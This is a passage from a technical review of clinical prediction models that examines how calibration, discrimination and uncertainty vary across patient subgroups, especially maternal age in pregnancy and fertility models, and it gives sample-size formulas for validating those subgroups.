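Set sizes can be compared between groups only if the sets contain the true answer equally often, that is, if they have equal coverage. In skin images, *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026) found that coverage was fairly stable across age, sex and body site, while set size varied. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) found lower coverage in several clinically important groups of hospital patients,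 although average coverage met the 90% target. A group's sets could therefore be small because they miss the true answer too often. Calibrating each group separately can fix this, but often makes the sets much larger.

Better use of the images can reduce an accuracy gap without data from more patients. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* describes a method that combines a different type of network with the removal of ambiguous areas from each image. Compared with a standard network, the method reduced the accuracy gap between racial groups by 38% in one dataset and 78% in another. Removing areas at random gave no significant improvement.

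### Equal uncertainty as a measure of fairness

Most fairness measures compare how often a model is wrong in each group. Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure*, propose comparing the model's uncertainty as well. They divide the average uncertainty in the minority group by the average in the majority group and treat a ratio below 0.8 or above 1.2 as unfair. They calculate separate ratios for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, using variance instead of entropy.

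They constructed three datasets to show that equal error and equal uncertainty are different requirements.

| Simulated case | Accuracy, minority and majority | Aleatoric ratio | Epistemic ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal aleatoric uncertainty | 0.95 and 0.95 | 4.68 | 1.01 |
| Unequal epistemic uncertainty | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.87 | 2.75 |
| Unequal error | 0.74 and 0.93 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

In the first case, though, the minority's high aleatoric uncertainty reflected poor calibration, not unpredictable outcomes. Its average was 0.493, close to the maximum of 0.5, which corresponds to a risk of one half. The network was therefore assigning these people probabilities close to 50:50, yet it classified 95% of them correctly, so their outcomes were easy to predict.

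Kuzucu and colleagues also tested the measure on predictions of reoffending based on US criminal records. Epistemic uncertainty was 1.55 times as high for the 3,175 Black defendants as for the 2,103 White defendants, and twice as high for the 4,997 men as for the 1,175 women. In both comparisons, the larger group had the higher uncertainty. Kuzucu and colleagues suggest balancing the numbers of men and women, but the data already included four times as many men, so a shortage of records on men is unlikely to explain their higher uncertainty.

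Equal aleatoric uncertainty is also an odd goal when the groups' true risks differ. In the British IVF example, even if the predicted chances of a live birth were exactly right for both women, the aleatoric uncertainty, measured by p(1 − p), would be twice as high for the 30-year-old as for the 40-year-old. By this standard, a perfect model would be unfair to 30-year-olds.

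## What pregnancy and fertility models show across maternal age

Maternal age is a difficult predictor because few women give birth at the oldest ages, the risk of many complications doesn't change by the same amount each year, and teenagers tend to have different risk factors from older mothers. A prediction for a woman of 45 can be uncertain because the development sample included few women like her, because the model assumes the wrong relationship between age and risk, or because the data can't separate the effect of age from the effects of the conditions that accompany it.

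### Few women and curved risks

The scarcity of data on older mothers depends on where the oldest group begins. According to *Time-series prediction of adverse birth outcomes in the U.S*, mothers over 34 made up 21% of the total in 2023. Starling and colleagues built their stillbirth model on records from 2004 and 2005, in which women in their forties made up 2.5% of pregnancies, women aged 50 or more made up less than 1 in 13,000, and teenagers made up 10%. Many studies split their patients at 35, which gives two groups large enough to analyze but puts a woman of 36 in the same group as a woman of 46.

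For some outcomes, the risk is higher at both ends of the age range. *Maternal age and perinatal morbidity* (Movahedinia, Soltaninejad and colleagues, 2026) compared 19,728 births at an Iranian university hospital. After adjustment for other risk factors, the odds of preterm birth were 1.48 times as high for mothers under 19 as for mothers aged 19 to 35 (95% interval 1.25 to 1.75). For mothers over 35, they were 2.94 times as high (2.68 to 3.22). The interval for adolescents is wider relative to the estimate, as expected given that there were fewer adolescents (1,570) than older mothers (3,451). The data need some caution because the paper reports that the hospital handles about 8,000 deliveries a year but counts fewer than 20,000 in five years.

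*Maternal near-miss prediction model development in Bahir Dar city administration, Northwest Ethiopia* presents a model of the risk that a woman will nearly die from complications of pregnancy or birth. Its coefficient for age is 0.12 per year, so each extra year raises the predicted hazard by about 13%, and a woman of 17 has 30% of the predicted hazard of an otherwise identical woman of 27. That may be right for this outcome. But if the true risk rises again among teenagers, as it did for preterm birth in Iran, the model will understate their risk however much data is used to fit it, because a single coefficient for age can't describe a risk that falls and then rises.

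### What comes with age

In the US stillbirth records, 7% of teenagers had at least one of eight conditions, such as diabetes, hypertension or kidney disease, compared with 8% of women in their twenties, 11% in their thirties and 15% in their forties. The 97,855 women in their forties with none of these conditions would have had about 142 stillbirths at the average rate for such pregnancies, 1.45 per 1,000. The 17,165 with at least one condition would have had about 49, at the higher average rate of 2.85 per 1,000. Those 49 are spread across eight conditions and all their combinations, so the records contain much less evidence about a 42-year-old with kidney disease than about a healthy woman of the same age.

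Movahedinia and colleagues found that social deprivation was most common among adolescent mothers and chronic illness among older mothers. They therefore adjusted the adolescents' results for insurance, antenatal care and smoking, and the older mothers' results for hypertension, diabetes and assisted conception. This choice is reasonable, but because the adjustments differ, the odds ratios of 1.48 and 2.94 aren't strictly comparable.

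If a model omits one of these age-related factors, the age coefficient absorbs part of its effect. In the US analysis by Sarnak and colleagues, teenagers' excess stillbirth hazard disappeared after adjustment for education, deprivation and other factors. A model without education and deprivation would therefore tend to overstate the risk for a well-off teenager and understate it for a deprived one. Neither teenager's uncertainty interval would reflect this error, because the model would have the same inputs for both.

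### Stillbirth: an interval for each woman

Starling and colleagues measured uncertainty in the predictions themselves. For each week of pregnancy from 34 to 42, their model estimates the probability that a baby who has survived to that week will be stillborn during it. The model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which sorts women into a few groups by characteristics such as age, ethnicity and diabetes. Each tree gives every group a smooth curve across the weeks of pregnancy, instead of the single number an ordinary tree would give. The method is Bayesian and generates many plausible versions of the whole set of trees. The middle 95% of their predictions for a given woman in a given week is her credible interval for that week.

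The smooth curves allow the estimate for week 41 to use data from weeks 40 and 42. The model has no similar smoothing across maternal ages. Its trees split age at cut-offs, so women on the same side of every cut-off get the same prediction if their other characteristics match.

The full dataset of 4,553,868 pregnancies was too large for the researchers' computers, so they kept all 7,175 stillbirths, sampled 83,903 of the live births, and rescaled the predicted risks afterwards. Leaving out 98% of the live births reduces precision only slightly, because precision depends almost entirely on the number of stillbirths. At the average stillbirth rate, the sample would include about 180 stillbirths and 2,100 live births among women in their forties. The standard error of their log-odds of stillbirth would be roughly √(1/180 + 1/2,100), or 0.078. With all 115,000 live births in that age group it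 would be 0.075, so sampling widens the interval by only about 4%.

The full data contain 339 women aged 50 or more, so the sample would include only about six, probably with no stillbirths among them. With so few, the trees are unlikely to separate these women from those in their forties, and the prediction for a woman of 51 is probably close to that for a similar woman of 47.

The researchers tested their intervals on simulated data, in three scenarios with 500 datasets each. On average, the 95% intervals contained the true risk 93% to 96% of the time. Intervals from ordinary Bayesian trees, without the smooth curves, contained it only 74% to 79% of the time, and those from three regression models based on flexible curves contained it 72% to 89% of the time. Most of the methods had similarly small average errors, so they differed mainly in how often their intervals contained the true risk.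 However, the simulated patients' characteristics were spread evenly over their range, with no rare group comparable to women over 50, so the good average coverage is weak evidence about coverage for the oldest women.

To show how a doctor might use the model, Starling and colleagues plotted the risk for five hypothetical women:

- a healthy woman in her early twenties, expecting her first baby
- the same woman with hypertension
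- the same woman with hypertension and diabetes
- a woman in her early twenties who has given birth before and whose baby is very small
- a woman in her early forties with diabetes, hypertension and other risk factors, whose labour doctors induce

The healthy young woman's risk is low and rises slightly at 41 and 42 weeks. The risk for the other three young women climbs steeply in those weeks. The older woman's risk is higher throughout but rises in nearly a straight line. The intervals are wider for unusual combinations of characteristics, but it isn't possible to tell from these five women how much of the extra width comes from age, because the older woman also differs from the healthy young one in her illnesses and induced labour, and the plots don't include a healthy woman of 42.

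Her combination of characteristics is extremely rare. If diabetes and hypertension were independent of age and of each other, only about 39 of the 4.55 million pregnancies would involve a woman in her forties with both conditions. The true number is certainly higher, because the two conditions are related and become more common with age. But even with ten times as many women and five times the average risk, there would be only about three stillbirths. The prediction must therefore come mostly from women who share only some of her characteristics, and its accuracy depends on how well the model combines them.

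All five intervals leave out the error in ultrasound estimates of the baby's size, which would make predictions more uncertain in practice. A doctor can't know the birth weight in advance and would have to enter an ultrasound estimate. The researchers used the recorded birth weight instead, which they consider a close enough substitute late in pregnancy.

### Miscarriage and preterm birth

Readers can sometimes work out part of the uncertainty in a patient's prediction from a published equation. *Fertility, time to pregnancy, and pregnancy outcomes among women with recurrent miscarriages* (Koki, Shields and colleagues, 2025) estimated the chance that a woman's next pregnancy will last beyond 24 weeks. More than 100,000 couples have used the online tool the researchers built from this work.

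The equation multiplies the odds of a viable pregnancy by 0.89 for each year of age (95% interval 0.84 to 0.95), and appears to count only the years above 35. For a woman with a body mass index of 25, three previous miscarriages, no previous births and no polycystic ovary syndrome, the predicted chance is about 73% up to age 35. At 43, after eight years of that reduction, it is about 51%. If the true multiplier were 0.84, her chance at 43 would be 40%, and if it were 0.95, it would be 64%.

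This range of 24 percentage points comes from uncertainty in the age coefficient alone. That coefficient adds no uncertainty for a woman of 30, but an error in it changes the prediction more with each year beyond that age. The straight line in the constructed cohort was less precise for women in their forties for the same reason. A full interval would also include the uncertainty in the other coefficients.

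There is little evidence on the model's accuracy. When Koki and colleagues tested it on 92 cases from clinics in Birmingham and London, the AUC was 0.65, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.76. The calibration slope was 1.05, close to the ideal value of 1, but its interval ran from 0.17 to 1.95, so the predictions could be far too spread out or far too close together. The researchers found no evidence of overfitting, but a test this small could easily have missed it.

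*A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) presents a model that predicts preterm birth from the electrical activity of the womb. The model uses conformal prediction, which gives each patient a set of possible answers, and can abstain when the set doesn't narrow to a single answer. A high abstention rate in one group would suggest that predictions for those women are less certain.

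The study compares subgroups by week of recording, not maternal age, and even these subgroups contain few preterm births. The 300 recordings include only 38, with 19 from recordings made up to 26 weeks and 19 from later ones. If the sets contained the right answer for 17 of the 19 women in one group, the observed coverage would be 89%, but the true coverage could be anywhere from about 69% to 97%. Dividing the women by age as well would leave very few preterm births among those over 40.

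### Live birth after IVF

The intervals in the remaining studies describe model performance. An interval around an AUC or an observed birth rate indicates how precisely researchers know a model's accuracy in a group, but it doesn't give a range for any one woman's risk. Neither these studies nor those on stillbirth, miscarriage and preterm birth compare the width of intervals for individual women's risks across maternal age bands.

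The IVF model from Nanning has the most detailed results by age. The table shows them for the 2,332 egg collections that Fu and colleagues set aside for testing.

| Woman's age | Egg collections | Live births | Average prediction | Observed rate (95% interval) | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 1,261 | 571 | within 1.8 points of observed | 45.3% (42.6–48.0%) | 0.695 (0.668–0.724) |
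| 35–37 | 446 | 139 | 33.0% | 31.2% (27.1–35.7%) | 0.719 (0.670–0.766) |
| 38–40 | 322 | 70 | 22.7% | 21.7% (17.6–26.6%) | 0.784 (0.727–0.837) |
| Over 40 | 303 | 28 | 8.3% | 9.2% (6.5–13.0%) | 0.712 (0.604–0.805) |

(The numbers of live births and the intervals for the observed rates follow from the published figures.)

The AUC interval is more than three times as wide for women over 40 as for women under 35. This is partly because the older group had fewer egg collections, but also because it had only 28 births, compared with 571 in the younger group. Researchers calculate an AUC by comparing women who had a live birth with women who did not, so its precision depends heavily on the size of the smaller group. The groups aged 38 to 40 and over 40 are almost equally large, but the younger group has two and a half times as many births and a much narrower interval.

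The oldest group had 28 births in 303 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6.5% to 13.0%. Although calibration looks excellent in this group, the model could be overstating these women's chances by more than a quarter, or their true chances could be more than 50% higher than it predicts. Twenty-eight births are too few to justify Fu and colleagues' description of the results as support for "reliable individualized counselling" of older women.

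The model's Brier score is better for older women mostly because their outcomes are easier to predict, as explained in the first chapter. Compared with a forecast that gives every woman her group's observed rate, the model's score is about 12% better for women under 35 but only about 3% better for women over 40.

"Over 40" also covers women with very different chances of a live birth. The researchers used SHAP, a method that splits each prediction into contributions from the individual predictors. Age contributed almost nothing at 37, −0.51 at 40, −1.63 at 43 and −2.33 at 45. If these values are on the log-odds scale, as is usual for this type of model, age alone roughly halves the odds of a live birth between 43 and 45. The average prediction for the group could be right even if the predictions were too low at 41 and too high at 45. The whole group had only 28 births, too few to usefully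 check each year separately.

Other features of the study matter more for older women. It excluded treatment cycles that never reached an embryo transfer, often those with the worst prospects. The observed rate of 9.2% therefore applies to women who reached a transfer, and a woman of 43 deciding whether to start treatment probably has a lower chance. About a third of the egg collections were second or later attempts, but the records didn't show which belonged to the same woman. The published intervals treat every attempt as independent, so they are slightly too narrow.

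The results by age also come from randomly splitting cycles from the same years into training and test sets. When the researchers trained the model on cycles from 2019 to 2022 and tested it on cycles from 2023 and 2024, the overall AUC fell from 0.762 to 0.712. The live birth rate had dropped from 36.2% to 28.7%, perhaps partly because recent patients had had less time to use their frozen embryos. The paper gives no figures by age for this harder test.

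### Small groups and a cut at 35

Some studies include too few older women for a good result to mean much. *Development and validation of a risk prediction model for postpartum metabolic syndrome* reports an AUC of 0.835 for 26 women aged 35 or over who had had diabetes in pregnancy, and cites this and similar results as support for the model's "broad applicability". The table gives no confidence interval. Even if half of the 26 women had the syndrome, a standard approximation gives an interval from about 0.68 to 0.99.

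Buciu, Novacescu and colleagues (2025) studied 700 patients and reported intervals for both age groups in *Development of a Risk Score for the Prediction and Management of Pre-Eclampsia*. The AUC was 0.92 (0.89 to 0.95) for women under 35 and 0.89 (0.85 to 0.93) for women over 35. The model seems to work about equally well in both groups, and the researchers estimated its accuracy with similar precision in each.

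The study's design makes these figures hard to trust. The researchers chose healthy controls of similar age to the women with pre-eclampsia, which removes most of the information about how age affects risk, yet the score gives points for being over 35. The score also gives three points for current hypertension, which is part of the definition of pre-eclampsia, so a high AUC is expected. Half the women in the study had pre-eclampsia, compared with 2% to 8% of all pregnant women, so the score would need recalibration before anyone could use it to estimate a woman's risk.

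Results within age groups matter when a model is used to choose between embryos. The two models in *AI prediction models based on time-lapse imaging for good embryos* use videos of each embryo and the woman's age. One predicts pregnancy and the other predicts whether the embryo has the normal number of chromosomes. In a treatment cycle, all the embryos come from the same woman at the same age, so her age can't help to choose between them. An AUC for all ages combined partly measures how well the model separates younger women's embryos from older women's, which doesn't help with this choice.

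This is why the researchers calculated the AUC within age groups. As noted in the first chapter, the intervals were wide and the researchers did not check calibration by age. They conclude that the videos provide information beyond age.

The embryo study produced the scores needed to estimate uncertainty for each embryo, but did not report their spread. The researchers trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting points, then combined the ten scores for each embryo into one. The AUC varied very little between networks. For the pregnancy model, its mean was 0.774 and its standard deviation was 0.007. However, models with nearly identical AUCs can still disagree about individual patients, as the intensive care networks did. The spread of the ten scores for each embryo would have shown any such disagreement caused by random choices in training.

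Lella, Nabi and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural networks for networked analysis of gestational diabetes risk factors*, checked their model by maternal age, ethnicity and body mass index in a cohort of 10,482 pregnancies. They labelled subgroups with few patients "under-powered" and avoided strong claims about fairness for them. But they also state that the AUC varies by no more than 2% across all the categories. They don't report each age group's size or results, so readers can't tell whether older mothers were among the under-powered groups.

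### A large register without results by age

*Machine Learning–Based First-Trimester Antenatal Risk Prediction for Adverse Maternal and Neonatal Outcomes* (2026) used much larger samples: 727,354 pregnancies in Sweden, 37,813 in Singapore and 5,934 in Chile. Separate models for each country predicted a combined outcome that included preterm birth, low birth weight, stillbirth and severe bleeding. The AUC was 0.65 in Sweden and Chile and 0.60 in Singapore. Existing ways of identifying high-risk pregnancies had AUCs of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.56 respectively.

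This comparison somewhat overstates the new models' advantage. The existing assessments only label a pregnancy as high-risk or not, and the AUC of a yes-or-no label is the average of the share of women with the outcome whom it flags and the share of women without the outcome whom it doesn't flag. A model that gives a full range of risks can get a higher AUC because it ranks women more finely. If the new models also gave only a yes-or-no label, set to flag about 30% of women without the outcome, their AUCs would be 0.60 in Sweden, 0.63 in Chile and 0.57 in Singapore. The advantage remains clear in Sweden and Chile but nearly disappears in Singapore.

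Rare outcomes were hard to model even in samples this large. The researchers also built separate models for the mothers' own complications, but left out the Chilean one because it was unstable with only about 260 cases. The Singapore model had an AUC of 0.64. Fewer than 1% of mothers there had such complications, and the researchers suspect that the model overfitted to a handful of severe cases.

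Maternal age was one of the most influential predictors in Sweden and Singapore, but the main results are broken down by country, type of outcome and period, not by age. The Swedish test set, with 145,471 pregnancies, would have been ample for reporting results by age. If women in their forties made up the same share as in the US stillbirth records, there would be about 3,700 of them. At the average rate, about 380 would have the adverse outcome, more than 13 times the number of births behind the IVF results for women over 40.

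Checking the Chilean model's predictions by age would have shown little. The average age was 27.6, with a standard deviation of 6.2, so if ages followed a bell curve, only about 27 of the 1,187 women in the test set would be 40 or older. At the average rate, six of them would have the outcome. The model's calibration slope was 1.45, which means its predictions were too close to the average and understated the highest risks. Six cases would be too few to determine whether the model understated older mothers' risk.

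## How to check a model group by group before use

The Swedish data in the previous chapter would have been large enough to test a model's predictions for women in their forties. In such a test, called external validation, researchers apply the finished model to patients whose data did not go into it and compare the predictions with what happened, both overall and within each group. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) describes external validation as an often neglected part of prediction research.

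The test data must come from different people than the development data. Researchers who predict preterm birth from the electrical activity of the womb commonly cut each half-hour recording into short segments. If they split the segments at random, the same pregnancy can appear in both sets of data. Some published models of this kind have AUCs as high as 0.97. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* kept each pregnancy's data together, and its model had an AUC of 0.493, no better than chance. This overlap may not explain the whole difference, because a different type of model has reached 0.74 to 0.78 without it.

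### What to measure in each group

The simplest check of calibration is the observed-to-expected ratio, or O/E. It is the number of patients in the group who had the outcome, divided by the sum of the predicted risks for everyone in the group. If a model predicts a 5% risk for each of 1,000 women and 60 of them have the complication, the ratio is 60/50, or 1.2, so the model understates the group's risk.

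A ratio of 1 can hide errors that cancel out. The calibration slope, β, detects one common kind. Researchers estimate it by fitting this line to the group's outcomes:

logit(actual risk) = α + β × logit(predicted risk)

A slope below 1, like the British IVF model's 0.74, means the predictions are too spread out. A calibration curve gives more detail because it shows the observed frequency at every level of predicted risk. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* reports a ratio of 1.00 for Black, White, male and female patients. However, the calibration curve's average distance from perfect calibration was 0.015 for Black patients and between 0.008 and 0.012 for the other groups.

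*Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025) defines a subgroup's AUC as the probability that a member with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a member without it. Unlike the overall AUC, this measure of discrimination compares patients only with others in their subgroup, so age can't help much within a narrow age band.

### How many women over 40?

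All these measures need an interval, and its width determines how much a check can show. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, give the standard error of the observed-to-expected ratio on the log scale:

SE(log O/E) = √((1 − φ) / (Nφ))

N is the number of patients in the group and φ is the proportion who have the outcome, so Nφ is the number of events.

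Suppose researchers want to estimate the O/E ratio for women in their forties to within a factor of 1.25, and 5% of these women have the complication. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of log O/E, so the standard error must be log 1.25 / 1.96 = 0.223 / 1.96, or about 0.114. The formula then gives Nφ = 0.95 / 0.114², or about 73 events. At a risk of 5%, observing 73 events takes about 1,470 women. If women in their forties account for 2.5% of pregnancies, as in the US stillbirth records, the researchers need about 58,000 pregnancies.

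The constructed cohort of 10,000 pregnancies would have only 13 events in this age group. The ratio would be known only to within a factor of 1.7, so even an exactly correct model could appear to greatly understate or overstate the risk.

The table shows the numbers for some other aims.

| Aim for women in their forties | Events | Women in their forties | Pregnancies of all ages |
|---|---|---|---|
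| O/E to within a factor of 1.25, risk 5% | 73 | 1,470 | 58,000 |
| The same, with a 90% chance of reaching that precision | 85 | 1,700 | 67,000 |
| O/E to within a factor of 1.25, stillbirth at 1.58 per 1,000 | 77 | 49,000 | 1.9 million |
| Calibration slope to within 0.15, risk 5% | 720 | 14,400 | 570,000 |

(The last row assumes that the women's predicted log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.5.)

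The second row follows an idea from Sadatsafavi and colleagues. The number of events varies by chance, so about half of all studies with 1,470 women would have fewer than 73 events and miss the target. A somewhat larger sample makes this unlikely.

The slope needs far more data because it depends on differences between the predictions within the group. Its standard error is roughly 1/(s√(Nφ(1 − φ))), where s is the standard deviation of the predicted log-odds. If a model gives all women in their forties nearly the same risk, no realistic sample would be large enough to estimate the slope well. A model whose predictions vary a lot needs less data. *External validation of clinical prediction models* simulated tests of a model for blood clots in the leg, whose log-odds had a standard deviation of 1.47. With 100 events, the interval for the slope was 0.46 wide on average, and the interval for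 the AUC was 0.09 wide.

Calibration curves are also unstable in small samples. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated covid-19 model, each with 100 patients. At predicted risks below 5%, the curves showed observed risks anywhere from 0 to about 30%. A common rule of thumb is to have 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it before drawing a curve. Riley and colleagues prefer to calculate the sample size for the specific model and population. For the covid-19 model, they calculated that 949 patients were needed, 408 of them with the outcome. A group with a narrower range of predicted risks would need more patients.

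Most of the 58,000 pregnancies would not help estimate the ratio for women in their forties. If researchers can select patients by age from a register, they need data on only the 1,470 women in that age group.

### "No significant difference"

Finding no statistically significant difference in a model's performance between groups does not show that it works equally well for everyone, although many studies conclude this. A study can easily miss an error in a small group. Suppose a model gives women in their forties a risk of 5% when their true risk is 7.5%. With 253 of these women, as in the constructed cohort, the interval for the observed-to-expected ratio would include 1 in about 56% of studies, which would therefore report no significant error.

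*Zero-shot multimodal pain estimation via synthetic pain simulation and domain-invariant learning* reports no significant differences between demographic groups and, more carefully than most papers, also gives the chance of detecting a real difference. For the smallest groups, such as the 26 elderly patients, this chance was only 58% to 65%, and the researchers do not claim to have ruled out smaller disparities.

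A very good result in a small group is equally weak evidence. In *Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn's disease*, the AUC was a perfect 1.000 for the 22 patients under 16. Only two of them did not respond to treatment, and the model identified neither as a non-responder at the threshold the researchers used. A model with a true AUC of 0.85 would reach 1.000 in such a group about one time in six.

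A study that sets out to compare groups should have enough patients to find a difference that matters. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for measures such as sensitivity, the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5% level, the total number of patients is:

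n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ₁²/p₁ + σ₂²/p₂) / d²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' shares of the sample. For sensitivity, σ² is sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / risk. If a model flags 80% of complications in younger women but 70% in women in their forties, and the risk is 5% in both groups, the study needs about 133,000 pregnancies at the usual mix of ages. Singh and colleagues also derive the most efficient mix, in which each group's share is proportional to its σ. If slightly more than half the women in the sample were in their forties, about 11,600 women would be enough.

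To show that a model works equally well, researchers can use an equivalence test. They choose the largest acceptable error in advance and conclude that performance is acceptable only if the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* recommends this approach, together with a power calculation. With a margin of 0.8 to 1.25 for the observed-to-expected ratio and a 90% interval, a perfectly calibrated model would need about 163 events to have an 80% chance of passing. At 5% risk, that means about 3,300 women in their forties, more than twice as many as are needed to estimate the ratio to within a factor of 1.25.

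### A fertility model that needed correcting

Cameron, Brian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting natural conception leading to live birth for couples with infertility*, checked their model separately for each cause of infertility. The model predicts a couple's chance of conceiving without treatment within a year of diagnosis and having a live birth. They used data from 7,086 couples at a clinic in Aberdeen, 891 of whom had such a birth.

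The calibration slope was 0.949 overall but 0.592 for the 290 couples with endometriosis, a condition in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it. Their observed-to-expected ratio was 1.122. Their C-statistic, which measures discrimination like the AUC, was 0.593, compared with about 0.65 for all couples. For couples with endometriosis, the researchers therefore multiplied the weighted sum of the predictors by their slope in the model's formula and online calculator. They did the same for a mixed group of rarer causes, whose slope was 0.601.

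This correction weakens the effect of every predictor, including the woman's age. In the original model, a woman of 36 has a 38% lower rate of conception leading to birth than a woman of 28. With the correction, the difference for women with endometriosis is about 25%. The paper's example predictions for endometriosis, 12.8% at age 25 and 5.2% at age 40, fall with age as steeply as those for other diagnoses, so they apparently don't include the correction. If the figure at 25 stayed the same, the corrected figure at 40 would be about 7.5%.

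The evidence for the correction is weaker than it looks, because the couples with endometriosis had only 26 births. The published interval for their observed-to-expected ratio runs from 1.060 to 1.188, but the formula above gives about 0.78 to 1.61. The researchers filled in missing values in 40 different ways and pooled the results, and the published interval probably reflects the variation between those versions more than the small number of births. If predictions vary as much among these couples as among all couples, the interval for the slope would run from roughly −0.1 to 1.3, so the true slope could well be 1.

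Partial pooling would be a reasonable compromise. If slopes vary between diagnoses with a standard deviation of 0.2, the pooled slope for endometriosis would be about 0.86, which calls for a much milder correction. The researchers also chose the correction after seeing the results and estimated it from the couples used to build the model. A test in new couples with endometriosis would show whether the correction helps.

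### Intensive care patients over 80

Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026), in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, predicted death within 30 days of admission to intensive care. They checked 18 subgroups among 9,806 patients set aside for testing. The AUC was 0.897 overall but 0.853 for patients aged 80 or over. The table shows this group and six others.

| Group | Deaths / patients | AUC (95% interval) | Average predicted risk | Observed risk | O/E (95% interval) |
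|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–49 | 114 / 1,968 | 0.955 (0.942–0.968) | 6.2% | 5.8% | 0.94 (0.78–1.12) |
| Aged 80 or over | 315 / 1,840 | 0.853 (0.829–0.875) | 16.8% | 17.1% | 1.02 (0.92–1.13) |
| Hispanic | 28 / 348 | 0.878 (0.808–0.937) | 8.8% | 8.1% | 0.92 (0.65–1.32) |
| Asian | 33 / 272 | 0.881 (0.827–0.931) | 10.3% | 12.1% | 1.17 (0.85–1.62) |
| Black | 69 / 895 | 0.906 (0.872–0.936) | 10.1% | 7.7% | 0.76 (0.61–0.95) |
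| Other or unknown race | 305 / 1,826 | 0.914 (0.898–0.929) | 13.7% | 16.7% | 1.22 (1.10–1.35) |
| Other type of unit | 20 / 819 | 0.911 (0.859–0.950) | 4.6% | 2.4% | 0.53 (0.34–0.82) |

(The numbers of deaths, average predicted risks and observed-to-expected ratios follow from the published figures.)

The model ranks the oldest patients less well, but their average predicted risk is almost exactly right. Part of the lower AUC probably comes from the narrow age range. Age is the model's strongest predictor, and the overall AUC includes many easy comparisons, such as between an 85-year-old who died and a 30-year-old who survived. The narrow range can't be the whole explanation, because age can't help much among patients aged 18 to 49 either, yet their AUC is the highest of any age group. Perhaps deaths in the oldest group depend more on frailty or other factors that the records describe poorly.

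*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) uses a method that could help separate these explanations. The researchers reweight the whole population to match the subgroup's mix of predictors or outcomes, then compare performance again. If the gap disappears, the mix of patients can account for it. For the oldest patients, the researchers would have to leave age out of the matching, since no younger patient matches an 85-year-old on age.

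A falling AUC can also accompany a calibration problem. In *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026), the AUC fell from 0.928 to 0.868 across age bands as the outcome became more common. Average calibration error rose too, from 0.096 in the youngest band to 0.173 in the oldest. The model therefore ranked older patients less accurately, and their predicted risks were further from the observed rates.

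Ismukhamedova and colleagues flagged a subgroup if its AUC was more than 0.03 below the overall value or its average prediction was off by more than 0.02. Five subgroups met one of these criteria, including the last three in the table. This rule is easy to apply, but it ignores the intervals. It doesn't flag Asian patients, whose gap is 0.018, although the model may understate their risk by a third or more. A fixed limit of 0.02 also suits only fairly common outcomes, because for an outcome as rare as stillbirth, a model could give every woman ten times her true risk and still pass.

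The subgroup audit used patients from the same hospital that supplied the data for building the model. In three other databases, the overall AUC was only 0.72 to 0.83. The average errors there were small, but the models overstated risk by up to 0.167 among the patients with the highest predicted risk.

### Many overlapping groups

If researchers test 20 unrelated groups at the 5% level, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even when the model is equally good for all of them. The Bonferroni correction lowers this chance to at most 5% by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) applies it when comparing each group with all other patients. The correction also makes real errors harder to find. In the example where a model gives 253 women in their forties a risk of 5% instead of 7.5%,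 the chance of detecting the error would fall from about 44% to about 14% if they were one of 20 groups tested.

In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) tested 158 overlapping groups of intensive care patients for a difference in AUC clearly above 0.05 between a random forest and a logistic regression. Nine groups met this criterion, but eight of them consisted entirely of cardiac patients, such as men with a cardiac diagnosis, so those eight are largely the same finding. Only the full cardiac group, with 3,386 patients, was large enough for a reliable test.

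Combining characteristics quickly made the groups too small to be useful. Three-quarters of the groups defined by one characteristic were large enough, compared with 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three. Cardiac patients aged 80 or over scored highest on Adu Bonsu's index, which combines the gap between the models with the group's mortality, but the 581 patients in this group were too few for a firm conclusion. Such rankings may not hold in other data, because the index in one half of the evaluation data had almost no correlation with the AUC gaps in the other half (0.03). In simulations with 25 patients per group and no true difference, the method still found one 61% of the time.

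Researchers may also fail to think of the group that matters. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, search for such groups with what they call an unfairness tree. For each characteristic, such as age, the method works as follows:

1. Put the patients in order of age.
2. At each age, calculate the share of all outcomes, and the share of all predicted risk, that belongs to patients up to that age.
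3. Record the largest gap between the two shares.
4. Shuffle the patients' outcomes and predictions together 500 times, leaving their ages in place, to see how large a gap chance alone produces.

The tree corrects for the number of characteristics tested, splits the patients on the one with the strongest evidence of a gap, and repeats the search within each part. In six models that predict death after a heart attack, built from the GUSTO-I trial, it repeatedly found differences by age, sex, blood pressure and severity of heart failure.

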